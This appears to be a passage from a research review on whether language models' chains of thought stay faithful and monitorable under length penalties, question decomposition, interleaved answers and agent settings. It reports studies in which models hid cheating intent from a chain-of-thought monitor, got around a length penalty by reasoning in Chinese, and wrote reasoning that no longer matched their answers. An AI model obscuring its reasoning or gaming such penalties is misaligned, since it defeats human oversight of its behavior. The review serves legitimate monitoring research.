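Training models to control the length of their reasoning tests more directly how length affects faithfulness. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on competition mathematics. They used ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's requested length and a group length penalty, which rewards correct outputs for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They tested L1 at three lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting in total.

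To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its chain of thought for the original one. For example, the chain might explain a diabetes prediction for one patient, and the related question might concern a similar patient with a higher genetic risk. The score is

(accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

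If the chain raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. The table shows two of these 11 and the cases that Lewis-Lim and colleagues identify as exceptions.

| Training | Model | Chain shortened by | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Olmo 3 7B | about 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Group length penalty | Qwen3-4B | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
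| Group length penalty | Qwen3-8B | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| ThinkPrune | Qwen3-8B | 42% | no reduction |
| ThinkPrune | Olmo 3 7B | 29% | no reduction |

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the answers rather than the reasoning chains. The trained models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, which no explanation could help anyone predict. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

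On the diabetes records, the original Olmo model's chains gave glucose as the deciding factor, and its answers tracked glucose almost perfectly. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, its chains still presented glucose as the main risk, but it answered "yes" for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The chains had become a poor guide to the model's behavior even though they were still long enough to name the main factor.

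Some of the inconsistency may come from the extra training on mathematics rather than from length pressure. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, so their main results can't separate the two effects.

Monitorability held up better. When a model adjusted its advice to please the user, the monitor's score was never more than 0.08 below its score for the original model, even when the chains were up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still disclosed the adjustment in a few words at the start, by summarizing the user's profile and connecting it to the advice.

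Misleading remarks in medical questions were harder to detect when the reasoning was heavily shortened. Under L1's 512-token target, the monitor's score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. One reason was that the monitor judged that 40% of Qwen3-8B's chains ignored the remark, up from 6%. The other was that Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark as confirmation of its own diagnosis instead of as the reason for it (37%, up from 11%).

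How much the chains were shortened predicted these losses better than their final length. Olmo's chains at the 512-token target were longer than Qwen3-8B's after ThinkPrune, yet the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo's and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B's. Developers therefore can't rely on one safe minimum length for every model.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to get around it by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. Shortening the reasoning can also cause harm that tests of faithfulness and monitorability would not detect. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that shortening frequently made models less safe, more prone to inventing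 facts or less reliable across languages.

### Splitting a question into separate parts

An older approach changes the structure of the reasoning instead of its length. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break a question into subquestions and answer those first. In one version, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the results.

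Answering each subquestion in a separate context makes it harder for irrelevant information to influence the answer. If the prompt includes a hint that a professor believes the composer of *The Magic Flute* died in Prague, a model that sees only "Where did Mozart die?" can't be swayed by it. The hint could still affect how the model splits the original question or combines the answers.

Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. Decomposition in a single text fell between factored decomposition and ordinary chain of thought on both measures. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a subquestion can omit context needed to answer it. The study used one model and four question-answering tasks, all too old to show how large the tradeoff would be for current reasoning models.

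Later methods have tried to avoid the tradeoff. In one approach, the model translates the problem into code or logic and a program computes the answer, so the answer must follow from the written steps. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning, which can't be translated into code or logic. The model may also have unstated reasons for translating the problem as it did.

Another approach keeps the ordinary format and trains the model to depend more on its steps. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue and measures the drop in the log-probability of its original answer. It then trains the model on continuations that the replacement disrupted. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, the average drop for Mistral 7B grew from 0.07 before training to 0.72 after. Replacing a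 step therefore made the original answer about half as likely, compared with about 7% less likely before training.

The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, a drop larger than the stated margins of error can explain. The training may also make models easier to mislead. A model that detects an irrelevant sentence and ignores it scores low on this measure, even though it has processed its reasoning carefully.

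### What partial answers and search results let a reader check

Interleaving gives the reader more to check, but most of those checks concern whether the text is true, not why the model gave its answer.

| What the reader sees | What the reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer: "The city is Vienna." | Whether Mozart died in Vienna | Whether the population figure came from this step |
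| Plan: "I will look up the population within the city limits." | Whether this is what the user wanted, and whether the model did it | Why the model chose this plan |
| Search result: "just over 2 million" | Whether the page gives that figure and is current | Whether the model used the page or already remembered the number |

ReAct's correct answers were based on invented facts less often than those from plain chain of thought. This makes the answers easier to verify, but it doesn't show that the stated thoughts caused the actions. Wei, Guo and colleagues matched each visible passage to the reasoning that supports it. This tests whether the passage follows from the reasoning, but not whether the model relied on that reasoning. Liang and colleagues describe the early plan as "concise" and "interpretable", but they compared formats on accuracy and token use, not faithfulness.

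Interleaving could make reasoning more or less faithful. Partial answers stay in the context, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments they improved accuracy only when they came during the reasoning, which suggests that the later steps used them. But rewarding partial answers puts training pressure on what the user sees. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing signs of cheating in the chain of thought taught models to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. Rewarding correct partial answers is much milder, but a model could still learn to write conclusions that match the answer key without deriving them.

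One direct test would be to train the same model in both formats, keep the reasoning about equally long, and then plant hints and corrupt steps in each. Researchers would also need to count hints mentioned in the hidden reasoning separately from hints mentioned in a partial answer, since the user sees only the partial answer.

### Whether agents act on their stated reasons

Researchers can alter an agent's written reasoning and see whether its next action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of tasks that differed in whether a log file was locked. With their own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, and neither moved the locked one. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning it had written for the other version. With reasoning that described the file as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B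 in 41, almost as often as they had moved the unlocked one.

In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the record of earlier events, the model's decision about whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs. The action depended far more on the written reasoning than on the record that the reasoning was supposed to summarize. This is strong evidence that the reasoning affected the action, but it also means that one wrong sentence can override correct information that the model can still read.

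*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated grid. Editing the agent's reasoning text strongly changed which action it preferred, and did so more than editing an internal signal that predicted how decisive it was. But the agent's preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, and changes in whether its stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of action. An agent can therefore depend on its reasoning text without simply correcting a belief and then changing its plan. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a more general test that replaces one thought with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point.

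Researchers can also alter or withhold the observations. In *The Magic Flute* example, they could change the search result from 2 million to 3 million. If the answer became 3 million, the model must have used the result. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have relied on memory or recognized that the new figure was wrong.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this with agents that take consequential actions, using ten combinations of model and surrounding software. Some agents acted even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence. They responded more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence alone. An agent that acts without decisive evidence may not rely on it when it is available. However, the paper measures only whether the evidence was available, not whether the model used it internally.

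Where information comes from may also affect whether the model acknowledges it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares identical text about a user's preferences placed either in the user's message or in a tool result. This isolates the effect of the source, but the researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the test can't show whether an agent is honest about why it chose to make a call.

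### Summaries as evidence

Nearly all these experiments used open models or had access to the raw reasoning. Customers of commercial models often see only a summary, and tests on summaries answer a different question. Suppose a model's raw reasoning mentions a hint in 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, and the summary keeps half of those mentions. The reader then sees the hint in

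0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of cases

If the raw chains mention the hint in 40% of cases and the summaries keep every mention, the summaries will also mention it in 40% of cases. Someone who tests only the summaries can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left the hint out. A summary could also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was.

Progress updates and final answers are a less direct record of how the model reached its answer than its reasoning is, because the model writes them for the user. Young cites earlier work suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. Consistent with this, Young found that hint-related words were about three times as common in the reasoning as in the answers. Similarly, when OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, the reasoning that the models wrote before replying gave monitors more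 information than the replies alone.

Customers can still test whether a summary or an update reveals what they need to know, for example by planting a false figure in a tool result and checking whether the update includes the figure's source. But they can't swap or corrupt reasoning that the provider returns only in encrypted form, so only the provider or a researcher with access to the raw text can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer.
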